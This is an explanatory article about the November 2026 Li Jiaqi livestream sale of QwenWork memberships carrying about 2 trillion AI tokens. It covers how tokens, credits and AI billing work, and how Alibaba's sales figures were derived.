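# The sale of 2 trillion AI tokens in a Chinese livestream, November 2026

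## What is an AI token, and how do people pay for AI use?

On the evening of Monday 2 November 2026, the Chinese livestreamer Li Jiaqi sold 100,000 one-month memberships of QwenWork, an AI office service run by the technology company Alibaba, in half an hour. Each membership cost 0.01 yuan instead of the usual 28. Together they carried an allowance of about 2 trillion tokens, according to Yicai Global's *Top Chinese Livestreamer Sells Two Trillion Tokens for Alibaba* (2026).

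A token is a small unit of text or other data that an AI model processes as input or produces as output. Providers measure the use of their models in tokens. Most people who use AI never see tokens, because a chatbot displays ordinary sentences while the provider counts tokens in the background.

### How a model splits text

A language model computes with numbers. To convert text, the system cuts it into pieces called tokens and turns each one into a number, according to the popular-science newspaper 科普时报 (2026). The tokens come from a fixed list called the model's vocabulary. A string of characters that appeared often in the text used to build the vocabulary has its own entry, while the system builds a rarer string from several smaller pieces, according to a teaching page from the University of New Mexico. The model writes its answer one token at a time, and software turns the numbers back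 into text.

An explainer on the website of Alibaba Cloud, Alibaba's computing arm, splits the English sentence "Nice to meet you." into five tokens: "Nice", " to", " meet", " you" and the full stop. Each space is attached to the word after it. The Chinese sentence 你好，我是通义千问 ("Hello, I am Tongyi Qianwen", the older Chinese name of Alibaba's Qwen models) becomes seven tokens: 你好, the comma, 我是, 通, 义, 千 and 问. The everyday two-character phrases for "hello" and "I am" are one token each, while the brand name takes a token for each of its four characters, presumably because those characters seldom appeared together in ordinary text.

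Qwen Cloud's *Token counting* gives a rough estimate of four English characters or one and a half Chinese characters per token. A Chinese memo of 1,500 characters is therefore about 1,000 tokens, though another company's model may split the same memo differently. Images given to a Qwen model also add tokens, about 326 for an image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels.

Chinese had no settled word for this kind of token until 25 March 2026, when the national committee for scientific terms released 词元 (*ciyuan*) for trial use (notice cited in Li and Wu, 2026, *智能时代的词元经济范式*). Two older translations were in use, but both had other meanings: 代币 is a blockchain coin, and 令牌 is a credential that lets a user into a computer system (刘, 2026, *“词元”成为Token的中文翻译*). In the new word, 词 means "word" and 元 means something like "origin" or "basic element"; 元 is also the character for the yuan. Liu Liehong of the National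 Data Administration, the official who promoted the term, called tokens "the settlement unit linking technological supply with commercial demand" (translated in Gordon, 2026, *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze, and a new word*). The English word is still used in Chinese, and appears in Latin letters in the headline of the first news flash about Li Jiaqi's sale (陈, 2026, *李佳琦直播间半小时卖出2万亿Token*).

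### Input, output and cached tokens

Providers charge different prices for input tokens, which the model receives, and output tokens, which it generates, so they count the two separately. Input includes the question, any standing instructions, attached documents and the conversation so far. Output includes the answer and the reasoning that many models write out before answering, which the user may never read.

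Alibaba Cloud's *Model inference pricing* lists Qwen4-Max, the company's flagship model, at 10 yuan per million input tokens and 30 yuan per million output tokens in its Beijing region. (The model went on general release on 16 November, two weeks after the broadcast. Its predecessor, Qwen3.8-Max, costs 12 and 36 yuan.) A sample usage record from Qwen Cloud gives an idea of what one short exchange costs. It has 50 input tokens and 300 output tokens, of which 245 are reasoning and only 55 are the visible answer. At the Qwen4-Max price:

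(50 × 10 + 300 × 30) ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.0095 yuan

That is a shade under what Li's viewers paid for a month.

Cached tokens are input tokens that the provider has processed before. When a new request opens with the same text as a recent one, such as the same long report followed by a different question, the provider can reuse its earlier work on that text and charge less for it. Alibaba Cloud's *Context Cache* lists the usual rates. Repeated text costs 20 percent of the normal input price if the reuse is automatic. A customer who sets up the cache deliberately pays 125 percent of the normal price to store the text, then 10 percent each time it is reused. The stored text expires after five minutes unless another request uses it. Qwen4-Max has separate rates, with cached input costing as little as 0.5 yuan per million tokens, a twentieth of the ordinary price, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

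Cached tokens are billed at a discount but still count toward the total. A million tokens of Qwen4-Max can therefore cost anywhere from 0.5 yuan, if all are cached input, to 30 yuan, if all are output. If the mix of token types is unknown, the number of tokens gives the price only to within a factor of 60, even for a single model.

### Why agents use so many

A chat reply like the one above uses a few hundred tokens. QwenWork uses more because it is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in many steps, using files, tools and websites. To turn a spreadsheet into slides, an agent may open and read the file, run a calculation, look at the result, draft a page, then check and correct it.

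Each of those steps is a separate request, and the model keeps no record of earlier requests, so the software resends the instructions, the contents of the file and the results of earlier steps every time. Alibaba Cloud charges for earlier turns of a conversation as new input on every later turn. Tools also add tokens, and Google's *了解和统计 token 数量*, a guide for developers using its Gemini models, shows a separate line for them in the usage count.

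The arithmetic explains why the totals climb so fast. Suppose a task starts with *c* tokens of instructions and files, each step adds *a* tokens to the record, and the agent takes *n* steps. The total input is then

*n* × *c* + *a* × *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2

The second term grows with the square of the number of steps. In an invented but modest case, a job starts with 10,000 tokens, adds 2,000 per step and runs for 20 steps. The record never exceeds 50,000 tokens, about the length of a short book in Chinese, but the model takes in 580,000 tokens in total. Doubling the number of steps to 40 more than triples that total, to 1.96 million.

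Caching can greatly reduce the cost, since nearly all of that input is repetition. If the agent in the 20-step case also writes 500 tokens per step, the job uses 590,000 tokens and costs about 6.10 yuan at the full Qwen4-Max price. If every repeated token comes from the cache at 0.5 yuan per million, the same 590,000 tokens cost about 1.05 yuan, excluding any charge for cache storage.

Published estimates of how many tokens a task uses vary. A complex agent task may take tens of thousands, according to *小词元如何撬动AI大产业* on the Chinese news site 环球网, while another report on the site gives several hundred thousand for a single complex operation. The second report also quotes Zhang Tianjie of Volcano Engine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, who says that the number of tokens per task has grown ten- or a hundredfold since people moved on from simple questions.

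Alibaba's own testing fits the higher figure better. In Work360, a test the company designed, the average task cost 11.16 yuan with Qwen4-Max, down from 26.58 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max, according to Techkoll's *Alibaba gör Qwen4-Max allmänt tillgänglig med lägre uppgiftskostnad och cyberspärrar* (2026), a second-hand account that draws on the Chinese technology site TechNode. If the Qwen4-Max cost was entirely for tokens at the Beijing list price, the average task needed at least 370,000 of them, even if all were output tokens charged at the highest rate, which is unlikely. The test may well include harder tasks than the average office worker would set.

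### Three ways of charging

Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max in three ways, which makes it a convenient example of how the industry charges.

Developers pay per million tokens through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to the model and receive answers. Each answer includes its token count, and the customer pays for the tokens used. In 环球网's *词元消耗量成AI产业发展“晴雨表”*, Cai Chiyu, an engineer at China's State Information Center, contrasts this with the older practice of buying a program once for a fixed price. The billing is exact, but it suits people who can write software, and customers learn what a job costs only when it is over. Shops now sell a version of this to the public as prepaid credit, which buyers top up when it runs out.

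With a monthly subscription, the buyer instead pays a fixed sum to use the service up to some limit, so the cost is certain but the amount of use is not. Xinhua's *Singles' Day delivers AI services into Chinese shopping carts* (2026) notes that someone who buys too large a quota wastes part of it, while someone who buys one that is too small runs out before the month ends. Fan Yubo, an economist at the Shandong Academy of Social Sciences, told the news agency that such packages make AI easier to understand and buy, much like mobile data. They also mean that a company can sell more tokens than its models process. The 2 trillion in Li's broadcast are an allowance, and the total includes each buyer's full quota even if they never log in to QwenWork.

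In the third method, customers pay for the provider's own unit, usually called a credit. The provider deducts credits from the customer's balance for each task, without necessarily showing how many tokens the task took. Alibaba's subscription for developers works this way, although it is called Token Plan. When the company moved the preview version of Qwen4-Max to the standard rate in late November, Kowalski (2026), in *Alibaba retires Qwen4-Max-Preview and switches the old ID to standard pricing*, advised subscribers to compare the credits they spent per task before and after the switch. API customers, by contrast, could look up the new price per token.

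These methods mix easily. The QwenWork card was a monthly subscription with 500 credits in it, and the publicity described it in tokens.

### Livestream commerce, Double 11 and Li Jiaqi

Alibaba sold the card through livestream commerce, a format much older than the product. A host presents goods in a live video and reads out viewers' comments, while viewers place orders in the same app as they watch. Caixin's *China’s ‘Lipstick Brother’ Livestreamer Sells Record $2 Billion of Goods* (2021) describes the format as a mixture of variety show, infomercial and group chat. Its busiest season is Double 11, also called Singles' Day, named after its date, 11 November. The day began as a celebration for people without partners, and Alibaba turned it into a shopping festival in 2009. It has since grown to several weeks of discounts and advance orders. In 2026 early sales opened on 20 October, as Global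 Times' *Not buying lipsticks but tokens?* (2026) reports, so Li's QwenWork broadcast fell in the middle of the season.

Li made his name by trying on make-up on camera, which earned him the nickname "Lipstick Brother" or "Lipstick King", and he once sold 15,000 lipsticks in five minutes. He later sold a wider range of goods. On the first day of the 2021 festival, he took advance orders for 12 billion yuan (about $1.9 billion) of products, from face lotion to Apple earphones, in a 12-hour show that drew nearly 250 million views. Caixin puts his usual daily views at the time at about 20 million. The 12 billion yuan was a record for Taobao, the Alibaba marketplace that carried the show, though it was an outside firm's preliminary estimate and some shoppers will have cancelled their orders. By comparison, the 100,000 QwenWork cards brought in about 1,000 yuan.

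## What happened in the broadcast of 2 November 2026?

Li's show began at about 7.30 pm on Taobao Live, Alibaba's livestream shopping service. Chen Yusen, a vice president of Alibaba Group and the chief executive of QwenWork, was his guest for the QwenWork segment and helped to sell the product. Li has more than 100 million followers, according to AsiaOne's *China's 'Lipstick King' confronts slower growth, AI disruption in livestream shopping* (2026). The Reuters report *China's 'Lipstick King' touts AI tokens in first for Singles' Day festival* (Yu and Baptista, 2026) notes that he had never sold an AI product before.

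The card must have gone on sale by 8.31 pm, because the first news reports, including 财经网's *李佳琦双十一卖Token，半小时卖出10万份千问办公会员* (2026), came out at 9.01 pm and already gave the sales for the first half hour. Viewers filled the comments with "321，上Token", roughly "3, 2, 1, tokens up". Livestream hosts in China use this countdown, usually ending in "link", just before the purchase link appears on the screen.

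Li sold 50,000 cards in the first ten minutes and nearly 100,000 in thirty, according to 华夏时报's *半小时卖出2万亿Token，李佳琦直播上架千问办公Token，CEO陈宇森现身* (2026). He averaged 5,000 a minute at first and about half that over the next twenty minutes. His lipstick record was 3,000 a minute, though a lipstick costs much more than the 0.01 yuan charged for a card. 数智奔流, a column of 10 November on the Chinese technology site DoNews, mentions that viewers were repeatedly urged to order.

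During the segment, Li asked Chen for an AI double of himself that could chat with his female viewers around the clock. Chen answered that AI could not replace Li Jiaqi, and that he would rather help fans use it to deal with chores. The Chinese reports then list leaving work on time, keeping cats and dogs company, and looking after family. Yu and Baptista take the remark to mean that AI would do everyday tasks and leave people more time for their families, which makes better sense than the literal reading, in which the listed activities are the chores.

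### How the hosts showed an invisible product

A token allowance can't be tried on or held up to the camera, so the hosts began with a comparison. They told viewers that tokens are the fuel that drives AI, just as cars need petrol and appliances need electricity, according to a Thai account of the evening, RYT9's *Alibaba แท็กทีม ราชาลิปสติก ไลฟ์ขายโทเค็น Qwen บน Taobao-Tmall*. The comparison explains why an AI service uses up tokens, but it is less helpful for judging quantities because a token, unlike a litre of petrol, differs from one company to the next.

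Most of the pitch consisted of tasks that viewers might want done. Shanghai Securities News describes three of them.

One was for parents, who give QwenWork a child's homework and test papers. The service sorts them and makes a small practice game aimed at the child's weak points. 数智奔流 describes the material as the questions the child got wrong. This is a job for an agent because it involves reading several files and building a game.

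In another demonstration, from Li's own trade, a livestream operator nicknamed Wangwang gave QwenWork the replay of a broadcast and the viewers' comments, and it produced a business analysis report with one click. *李佳琦直播间上架20万亿Token 陈宇森演示AI生成直播纪要* (2026), a short video that 长江云新闻 posted at 10.15 pm, shows Chen generating minutes of the livestream, also with one click. This may be the same demonstration under another name. According to Global Times, Li added that his business already uses AI and big data to compile shopping rankings in real time.

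The third task was a world map of fishing spots, which Li, a keen angler, asked for during the show, according to 界面新闻's *李佳琦首次带货AI算力，半小时卖出2万亿Token* (2026). After a simple exchange of messages, QwenWork made the map and put it online, where several people could use it at once. This task was the furthest from office work and looked the least rehearsed, though Li and Chen may well have agreed on it beforehand.

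The hosts also showed more ordinary jobs, such as drafting documents, making slides and writing a weekly report. Neither Shanghai Securities News nor 界面新闻 reports how long any task took or how many tokens it used, so readers can't relate the demonstrations to the 2 trillion tokens in the headlines.

The segment featured AI hardware as well as the card. Yu and Baptista mention AI-enabled laptops and workplace devices, and RYT9 lists AI laptops, a voice recorder and a desktop robot, all connected with Qwen. The figures Alibaba released for the evening cover only the card.

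### Where the sales figures come from

Every sales figure for the broadcast traces back to Alibaba. Yu and Baptista attribute the figure of 100,000 cards to "the company". 零态LT (2026), in *李佳琦卖出2万亿Token，AI开始走进购物车*, names the QwenWork team as the source of both the card count and the 2 trillion token total. DoNews' *李佳琦开始卖Token，AI终于走进了直播间* describes the token total as officially disclosed data. Global Times and 陈, who covered the sale for the Chinese edition of Yicai, say only that they "learned" the figures.

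Many of the Chinese reports also seem to come from a single text. 财经网 and National Business Daily both published at 9.01 pm and called the tokens a "new hit" of Double 11 in almost identical sentences. An article published by Shanghai Securities News at 10.33 pm shares whole paragraphs with one in Yangtse Evening Post at 7.26 the next morning. Both include the lipstick record, the exchange about the AI double and the same three demonstrations in the same order, though Yangtse Evening Post added that Chen's answer won over the fans. The most likely explanation is that Alibaba sent newsrooms a prepared text during the show. It also supplied the photograph in Global Times, which is credited "Courtesy of Alibaba".

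A dozen matching reports are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to twelve. None cites a count of the orders by anyone outside Alibaba. By contrast, Yu and Baptista's total of 1.70 trillion yuan for the whole 2025 festival comes from Syntun, an outside data company.

There is still little reason to doubt the card count. Taobao processes the orders, so Alibaba can read the number off its own system, and it would gain little by adding a few thousand cards at 0.01 yuan each. The token total is not a count at all. Alibaba multiplied the cards by an allowance that it had set itself, and the two published figures imply about 20 million tokens per card:

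2,000,000,000,000 ÷ 100,000 = 20,000,000

Reports differ on whether Li sold 100,000 cards or "nearly" 100,000. The figure of 100,000 appeared on the night, and "nearly" became common from the next day. Since 零态LT attributes "nearly" to the QwenWork team, the true count was probably a little under 100,000. The difference has little effect on the token total, because even 97,000 cards would carry 1.94 trillion tokens, which rounds to 2 trillion.

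Yu and Baptista wrote that it was unclear how much Alibaba had discounted the token plans, but 华夏时报, Yicai Global and RYT9 all give this card's usual price as 28 yuan.

| Published | Report | Cards sold in half an hour | Tokens | Source given for the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 Nov, 9.01 pm | 财经网 | 100,000 | 2 trillion | None |
| 2 Nov, 9.01 pm | National Business Daily | 100,000 | 2 trillion | None |
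| 2 Nov, 9.20 pm | 陈 | 100,000 | 2 trillion | "Learned" by the reporter |
| 2 Nov, 10.15 pm | 长江云新闻 | Not given | 20 trillion put on sale | None |
| 3 Nov | Yu and Baptista | 100,000 | 2 trillion | Alibaba |
| 3 Nov | Yicai Global | 100,000 | 2 trillion, then 20 trillion | None |
| 3 Nov | 华夏时报 | Nearly 100,000 | 2 trillion | None |
| 4 Nov | 零态LT | Nearly 100,000 | 2 trillion | QwenWork team |

### Two trillion or 20 trillion?

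The only serious conflict is within one Yicai Global article, which gives 2 trillion tokens in its headline and opening sentence but "around 20 trillion" sold by Li in the next paragraph. The two figures cannot both describe the same half hour. At 20 million tokens per card, 20 trillion tokens would take a million cards, ten times the number in the article.

The 20 trillion figure is probably the amount offered for sale, which Yicai Global reported as the amount sold. The title and caption of the video from 长江云新闻 also give 20 trillion, but with the verb 上架, which means to put goods on the shelf. If this reading is right, Alibaba made a million cards available, and Li sold about a tenth of them in the first half hour. The Chinese report by 陈, from the same news group as Yicai Global, gives only the 2 trillion figure.

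The best-supported figure for tokens sold is about 2 trillion, in the first half hour. The 20 trillion figure could also be the total for the whole evening, but then Li would have sold another 900,000 cards after the first half hour, and Alibaba would surely have advertised a million sales rather than 100,000. 零态LT on 4 November, DoNews on 5 November and 数智奔流 on 10 November all still used the half-hour figure. Li may have sold more cards later that night, but Alibaba's published count covers only the first half hour.

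If a million cards were on offer, there was less of a rush to buy them than the coverage suggests. Shanghai Securities News described the card as much sought after, but about 900,000 would have been left after half an hour, and orders were already slowing. This inference rests on a video title and a caption, so it is less certain than the number of cards sold.

### In what sense was it a first?

Several claims that the sale was a first circulated after the broadcast. The narrowest is that Li had not sold AI products before. Global Times called it the first time any top Chinese livestreamer had offered AI computing power as merchandise, though "computing power" is a loose description, since buyers got a month's membership of a finished service. 21st Century Business Herald made much the same claim, that a leading e-commerce livestream was selling tokens for the first time. Yu and Baptista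 claim that token packages had never before been a significant consumer category at Singles' Day.

Tokens had been sold online before Li's broadcast. 21st Century Business Herald notes that Tmall, Alibaba's marketplace for brands, had opened a token recharge centre in September. Other livestreams also sold AI use that autumn, and 数智奔流 gives two cases. The retailer JD.com bundled several companies' token packages with computers and contract phones in a livestream run by its own purchasing staff. The office service of Doubao, ByteDance's AI brand, sold subscriptions in regular broadcasts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The column places these in the two months up to 10 November, so some may have come after Li's show.

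The Doubao broadcasts are the closer precedent because they sold AI use by itself, while JD.com offered it with hardware. But in the Doubao broadcasts, a company sold its own service on its own channel, mostly to people already interested in AI, as 数智奔流 observes of such official streams. Li was the first leading livestreamer to offer AI use as a separate product to an audience that had come for ordinary Double 11 shopping.

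## What did one card buy, and how much is 2 trillion tokens?

Each card gave Li's viewers one month of QwenWork's basic personal membership, with 500 credits to use on tasks. Each Taobao account could order one card, and only people new to QwenWork could activate it, according to DoNews' *321，上Token* (2026). The 100,000 orders therefore came from roughly 100,000 different accounts. Existing QwenWork users could presumably order a card but not activate it, so the number of usable cards may be a little lower than the number sold.

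### Credits and standard mode

At its list price of 28 yuan, the card was the cheapest paid plan for QwenWork. When Alibaba began testing the service on 27 July, the two personal plans cost 78 and 158 yuan a month, according to 智东西's *千问办公悄悄上线！实测7分钟做好财报PPT* (2026). 象先志's *Qwen3.8，是千问办公的“塞尔达”吗？* (2026) gives 98 and 198 yuan for the public launch a week later. Neither article mentions a plan at 28 yuan, so Alibaba probably added the basic membership less than three months before the broadcast. At list price, the card costs 0.056 yuan per credit, more than the 0.049 yuan per credit of the 98-yuan plan, which includes 2,000 credits a month.

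Alibaba has given away more than 500 credits on other occasions. In July every newly registered user received 2,000, valid for 90 days. On 30 November, four weeks after the broadcast, the company offered a free month of the 98-yuan plan to anyone in China who works in online retail, according to the technology news site IT之家 in *阿里千问办公送全国电商人一个月免费会员* (2026). The offer was open to shop owners, designers, customer-service staff and livestream hosts, among others, on any platform, and it included four times the credits that Li's viewers had bought for 0.01 yuan.

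Besides the credits, the card gave access to QwenWork's standard mode for everyday office work. According to 零态LT, whose sources include QwenWork's website, the service charges credits for tasks that need a lot of computing, such as images, audio and video. Standard mode dates from 26 August, when Alibaba released a smaller model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and announced that QwenWork would in future have just two settings, standard and advanced. Alibaba estimates that standard mode can handle about 95 percent of everyday tasks, according to 杭州网's *AI“打工搭子”又升级了！* (2026). Qwen3.8-Flash has 125 billion parameters, the learned numbers a model computes with, but uses only about 6 billion of them for any one token, so tokens are cheap to process and Alibaba can afford to be generous with them.

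It is less clear whether the card's standard mode was unlimited. IT之家 calls the 98-yuan plan unlimited and says subscribers can use Qwen3.8-Flash as much as they like. 零态LT describes the basic membership in similar terms but does not say that it had no limit. 紫牛新闻's *千问办公推出全新模式，Agent迎来量大管饱时代* (2026) shows that the August publicity for standard mode promised only that tasks would use fewer credits. Alibaba may have dropped the credit charge for ordinary documents between August and November, though the hosts' examples in the broadcast do not fit that explanation well.

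Two other Alibaba subscriptions are easy to mistake for the card. One is the office assistant that the Qwen app, Alibaba's general consumer chatbot, has sold since August for 19, 49 or 128 yuan a month. TechNode's *Alibaba’s Qwen app introduces paid office assistant plans* (2026) covers it in English, where the names are almost identical. This membership is not measured in tokens or credits. Its three levels give 2, 5 and 20 times the free quota, according to 南都N视频's *千问推出办公助理付费服务* (2026), and anyone can use the basic functions for free.

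The other is Token Plan, the subscription for developers. Its Credits, described in Alibaba Cloud's *Overview*, also work in QwenWork, but they are a different unit from the 500 credits on the card. At the time of the broadcast, the cheapest Token Plan cost 39 yuan for 11,500 Credits, and a week later Alibaba raised the quota to 20,000 at the same price, as 北京商报's *千问AI平台上调Token Plan个人版订阅额度* (2026) reports. On the night of the sale, a card at list price cost about 16 times as much per credit as that plan, so the two kinds of credit must buy very different amounts of work.

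### How 500 credits became 20 million tokens

Dividing the 20 million tokens on each card by the number of credits gives the value of one credit:

20,000,000 ÷ 500 = 40,000 tokens

The news flash from National Business Daily on the night gave the total without any working, and Yicai Global wrote only that the cards were "equivalent to" about 2 trillion tokens. The rate appeared four weeks later, in the announcement of the free month for online retailers. There QwenWork's official account valued one credit at 40,000 tokens and the 2,000 credits of the 98-yuan plan at 80 million. The match is exact, which leaves little doubt about how Alibaba arrived at its headline figure:

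100,000 cards × 500 credits × 40,000 tokens = 2,000,000,000,000 tokens

The rate of 40,000 tokens per credit can only be a rough average, since a credit that always bought exactly that many would be worth far more on some tasks than on others. Alibaba published task estimates with the rate, but cautioned that they come from standard tests and that actual use varies with the content and complexity of the task.

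Alibaba's prices for developers suggest that the rate of 40,000 tokens per credit is for its small model, Qwen3.8-Flash, and that advanced mode uses up credits faster. At the card's list price, a credit costs 0.056 yuan. Through the API, 40,000 input tokens cost 0.04 yuan with Flash and 0.48 yuan with Qwen3.8-Max, the flagship on general release at the time of the broadcast. If the rate applied to Max, QwenWork would be selling tokens for about an eighth of the developer price. Heavy use of cached input could close most of that gap, but the small model is the simpler explanation.

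This makes the 2 trillion an odd total. If ordinary work in standard mode used no credits, the tokens processed there did not count toward the 20 million per card, and a heavy user could go far beyond 20 million in a month. Buyers would have needed credits only for images, video and advanced mode, where each credit probably covers fewer than 40,000 tokens. Alibaba would then have converted credits to tokens at a rate suited to its cheap model, though buyers needed the credits only for expensive work. If standard mode did use credits, the total makes more sense, but the card was not unlimited.

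Either way, the 2 trillion figure comes from converting credits into tokens, not from computing that Alibaba reserved for buyers. A company could double such a total by counting twice as many tokens per credit, without letting buyers make any more slides. There is no sign that Alibaba did this, since the rate on 30 November was the same as the one implied on 2 November.

### Fifty slide decks or two heavy tasks

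In the broadcast, Li said the 500 credits would cover about 50 slide decks, 160 weekly reports in Word or 250 Excel spreadsheets. 数智奔流 adds a fourth option of 20 high-definition images. Each option would use up all the credits.

| Task | Number from 500 credits | Credits each | Tokens each, at 40,000 per credit | Cost each at the list price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet | 250 | 2 | 80,000 | 0.11 yuan |
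| Word report | 160 | 3.1 | 125,000 | 0.18 yuan |
| Slide deck | 50 | 10 | 400,000 | 0.56 yuan |
| High-definition image | 20 | 25 | 1,000,000 | 1.40 yuan |

The image is the clearest case of a credit measuring cost rather than tokens. Making one picture probably doesn't literally use a million tokens, but it takes far more computing than a page of text, so Alibaba charges more for it.

The examples also make sense only if documents use up credits. But with unlimited standard mode, a buyer could make 160 Word reports and still have all 500 credits. The hosts may have been describing advanced mode, or they may have wanted a number that viewers could picture.

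The office figures are believable for a simple job. The invented agent from the first section has taken in 400,000 tokens after 16 steps, which is the amount allowed for a slide deck. The allowance for a Word report covers seven or eight steps, and the allowance for a spreadsheet covers five or six. When 智东西 asked QwenWork for a deck in July, the service divided the job into six parts, from extracting the data to checking and repairing the file, so 16 steps seems reasonable if nothing goes wrong.

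Users who tried harder tasks got much less out of their credits. 智东西 first had QwenWork turn the quarterly results of Alphabet, Google's parent company, into a slide deck. In seven minutes it produced 12 pages with 11 charts, and the main figures matched Alphabet's own. QwenWork then summarised a podcast in two minutes and sent the summary as a document in Feishu, ByteDance's office app. It also wrote an article, but garbled the text when converting it to a Feishu document. Finally, it spent an hour and eight minutes building a website for an imaginary electronics shop, with eight products and their pictures. The whole session used about 1,000 credits, the contents of two cards.

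智东西 does not break the total down by job. At the rates quoted in the broadcast, the deck would have used about 10 credits, and eight product pictures would have used 200. Most of the rest probably went on the website, which took nearly all the time.

象先志 recounts the experience of another tester, who asked QwenWork for a web page with a 3D simulation of a rocket. The job took two hours and failed three times before it produced something usable. It used 2,000 credits, or four cards, and the tester couldn't tell how many of those credits had gone on useful work. 象先志 points out that an agent's customer pays for each failed attempt, whereas the maker of ordinary software pays to fix its bugs. An estimate such as 50 decks per card leaves out repeated failures, which on a long job can easily use more credits than the successful attempt.

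Both trials took place before standard mode existed. 智东西 used a preview of Qwen3.8-Max, a much more expensive model than Flash. In Alibaba's tests with real office tasks, standard mode cut token use by 75 percent on average. If credits fell by the same proportion, 智东西's session would need 250 credits, or half a card, and the rocket page would need 500, or a full card. The rocket estimate is optimistic, because a smaller model may fail more often at difficult programming.

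The third case, from November, involves the card itself. A heavy AI user, who normally uses 120 million tokens a day, told 数智奔流 that two relatively demanding tasks had used up the card. The account is anonymous and does not describe the tasks. But at Alibaba's rate a card is worth 20 million tokens, a sixth of this user's normal daily use, and would last about four hours. The result also suggests that the user was working in advanced mode or generating media, or else that standard mode on the basic card did use credits.

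One card can cover 50 slide decks but only two longer tasks because an agent's token use grows much faster than its number of steps. The hypothetical agent uses 10 million tokens, half the card, in about 96 steps. That is six times as many steps as the slide deck took and 25 times as many tokens. Someone who only wants a weekly report could well find the card ample for a month, while someone who has an agent build software might use it up in an afternoon.

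### What would the tokens have cost?

Buyers paid 1,000 yuan in total, about $150 at the exchange rate Yicai Global used. At the list price, the same 100,000 cards would have brought in 2.8 million yuan, or about $420,000. The list price of a card, divided by its allowance, comes to

28 ÷ 20 = 1.4 yuan per million tokens

In the broadcast, a million tokens cost 0.0005 yuan, so one yuan would have paid for 2 billion.

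The list value is a fair guide because 1.4 yuan per million tokens is a normal price for a small model. Developers pay 1 yuan per million input tokens and 3 yuan per million output tokens for Qwen3.8-Flash, which averages 1.4 yuan per million when output makes up a fifth of the tokens. Phone companies charge similar prices. All three of China's large operators launched token packages in May, according to DoNews, and China Unicom's package of 45 million tokens for 49 yuan costs about 1.09 yuan per million.

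| Way of buying | Yuan per million tokens | Price of 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| The card in the broadcast | 0.0005 | 1,000 yuan |
| China Unicom's 49-yuan package | 1.09 | 2.2 million yuan |
| QwenWork's 98-yuan plan | 1.23 | 2.5 million yuan |
| The card at its list price | 1.40 | 2.8 million yuan |
| Qwen3.8-Flash through the API | 1 input, 3 output | 2 to 6 million yuan |
| Qwen4-Max through the API | 10 input, 30 output | 20 to 60 million yuan |
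| Qwen3.8-Max through the API | 12 input, 36 output | 24 to 72 million yuan |

The API prices in the table leave out the discount for cached input, which matters a great deal for agents. In the 20-step example from the first section, the agent takes in 580,000 tokens and writes 10,000. With Qwen3.8-Flash, that costs 0.61 yuan without caching, or about 1.03 yuan per million tokens. If Alibaba's usual discount for automatic caching applies and all the repeated text qualifies, the cost falls to about 0.31 yuan per million. Depending on caching, 28 yuan would therefore buy about 27 million to 90 million tokens of the same model through the API, compared with the card's 20 million.

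Per token, the card at full price is more expensive than the API. But it also includes software that turns the tokens into a finished spreadsheet, and possibly unlimited use of standard mode. Most of Li's viewers would find that more useful than an API, since they can't program. At API prices, what they received was worth a few million yuan at most if the tokens came from the small model, and Alibaba may never have to supply all of them. The discount's cost to Alibaba per lasting customer depends on how many buyers stay.

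### Six minutes of China's token use

Two trillion sounds enormous because few people have an everyday amount to compare it with. According to figures from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, that DoNews cites, China used about 500 trillion tokens a day in June 2026. At that rate, the country gets through 2 trillion in just under six minutes:

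(2 ÷ 500) × 1,440 minutes = 5.76 minutes

The National Data Administration's official totals are lower. Average daily use in China was 100 billion tokens in early 2024, 100 trillion at the end of 2025 and more than 140 trillion in March 2026, according to Global Times' *Token calls exceed 140 trillion* (2026). At the early 2024 rate, the 2 trillion tokens Li sold in half an hour would have lasted the whole country 20 days.

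| Point of comparison | Reported use | Time to use 2 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| China, early 2024 | 100 billion a day | 20 days |
| China, end of 2025 | 100 trillion a day | 29 minutes |
| China, March 2026 | 140 trillion a day | 21 minutes |
| China, June 2026 | 500 trillion a day | 6 minutes |
| OpenRouter, early 2026 | 6.4 trillion a week | 2.2 days |
| OpenRouter, end of October 2026 | 194 trillion a week | 1 hour 44 minutes |

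OpenRouter is a platform that lets developers around the world use many companies' models with a single account. Its totals, which Yicai Global reports for the leading models, cover only traffic on the platform, and most chatbot users don't use it. The totals rose about thirtyfold in ten months, which is a separate sign of how fast demand is growing.

The June figure for China calls for more caution than the others because it is 3.6 times the official figure for March, an unusually large rise for three months. DoNews describes June as nearly four times December 2025, which puts December at a little over 125 trillion tokens a day, not far from the official 100 trillion. The academy's series does not show when the jump came, but steady growth from December to June would put March at about 250 trillion, well above the official 140 trillion. Either use surged in the spring or the academy counts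 some tokens that the administration leaves out.

Neither DoNews nor Global Times explains how the totals were compiled, and several choices could account for the difference. A count that includes cached tokens in full will be much higher than one that leaves them out. The totals may or may not include tokens that technology companies use internally or that Chinese models process for customers abroad. "Six minutes" is therefore best read as a range from a few minutes to half an hour. On any of the 2026 figures, Li sold a tiny fraction of the tokens China uses.

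Both comparisons also overstate the sale's relative size, because they measure tokens sold against tokens used. Buyers had a month to use their tokens. If they used them all, the cards would add about 67 billion tokens a day, or roughly 1/7,500 of the June total.

By a crude measure, one card held about a month's supply of tokens for the average user in China. The country had more than 700 million users of generative AI by the middle of 2026, according to figures from the China Internet Network Information Center that 零态LT quotes. Dividing the June total among them gives about 710,000 tokens per user per day, so the 20 million on one card would last 28 days. But that average includes the tokens companies use, so an ordinary person asking a chatbot for recipes uses far fewer.

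People who run several agents at once can use far more. Qiao Zhongliang, the founder of 小雨智造, uses 150 billion tokens a month with four or five agents working on their own, DoNews reports. At the start of the year, his whole company used about 4 billion. His personal monthly use equals the allowance on 7,500 cards, and at that rate he would need a little over 13 months to use everything Li sold.

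Such cases help explain the national totals, which are a poor guide to how much useful work gets done. Each failed attempt at the rocket page, for example, added to the total. In an interview with Global Times, Zheng Weimin, a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Engineering, compared judging AI by token use to paying employees according to how many tokens they consume.

### Did the price of tokens double?

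DoNews also reports that the "normalised average price" of tokens in China rose from 6.8 yuan to 13.46 yuan between December 2025 and June 2026. It concludes that entry-level packages have become cheap while tokens themselves have become more expensive. If that average is per million tokens, the usual unit, the card's list price of 1.4 yuan was about a tenth of it.

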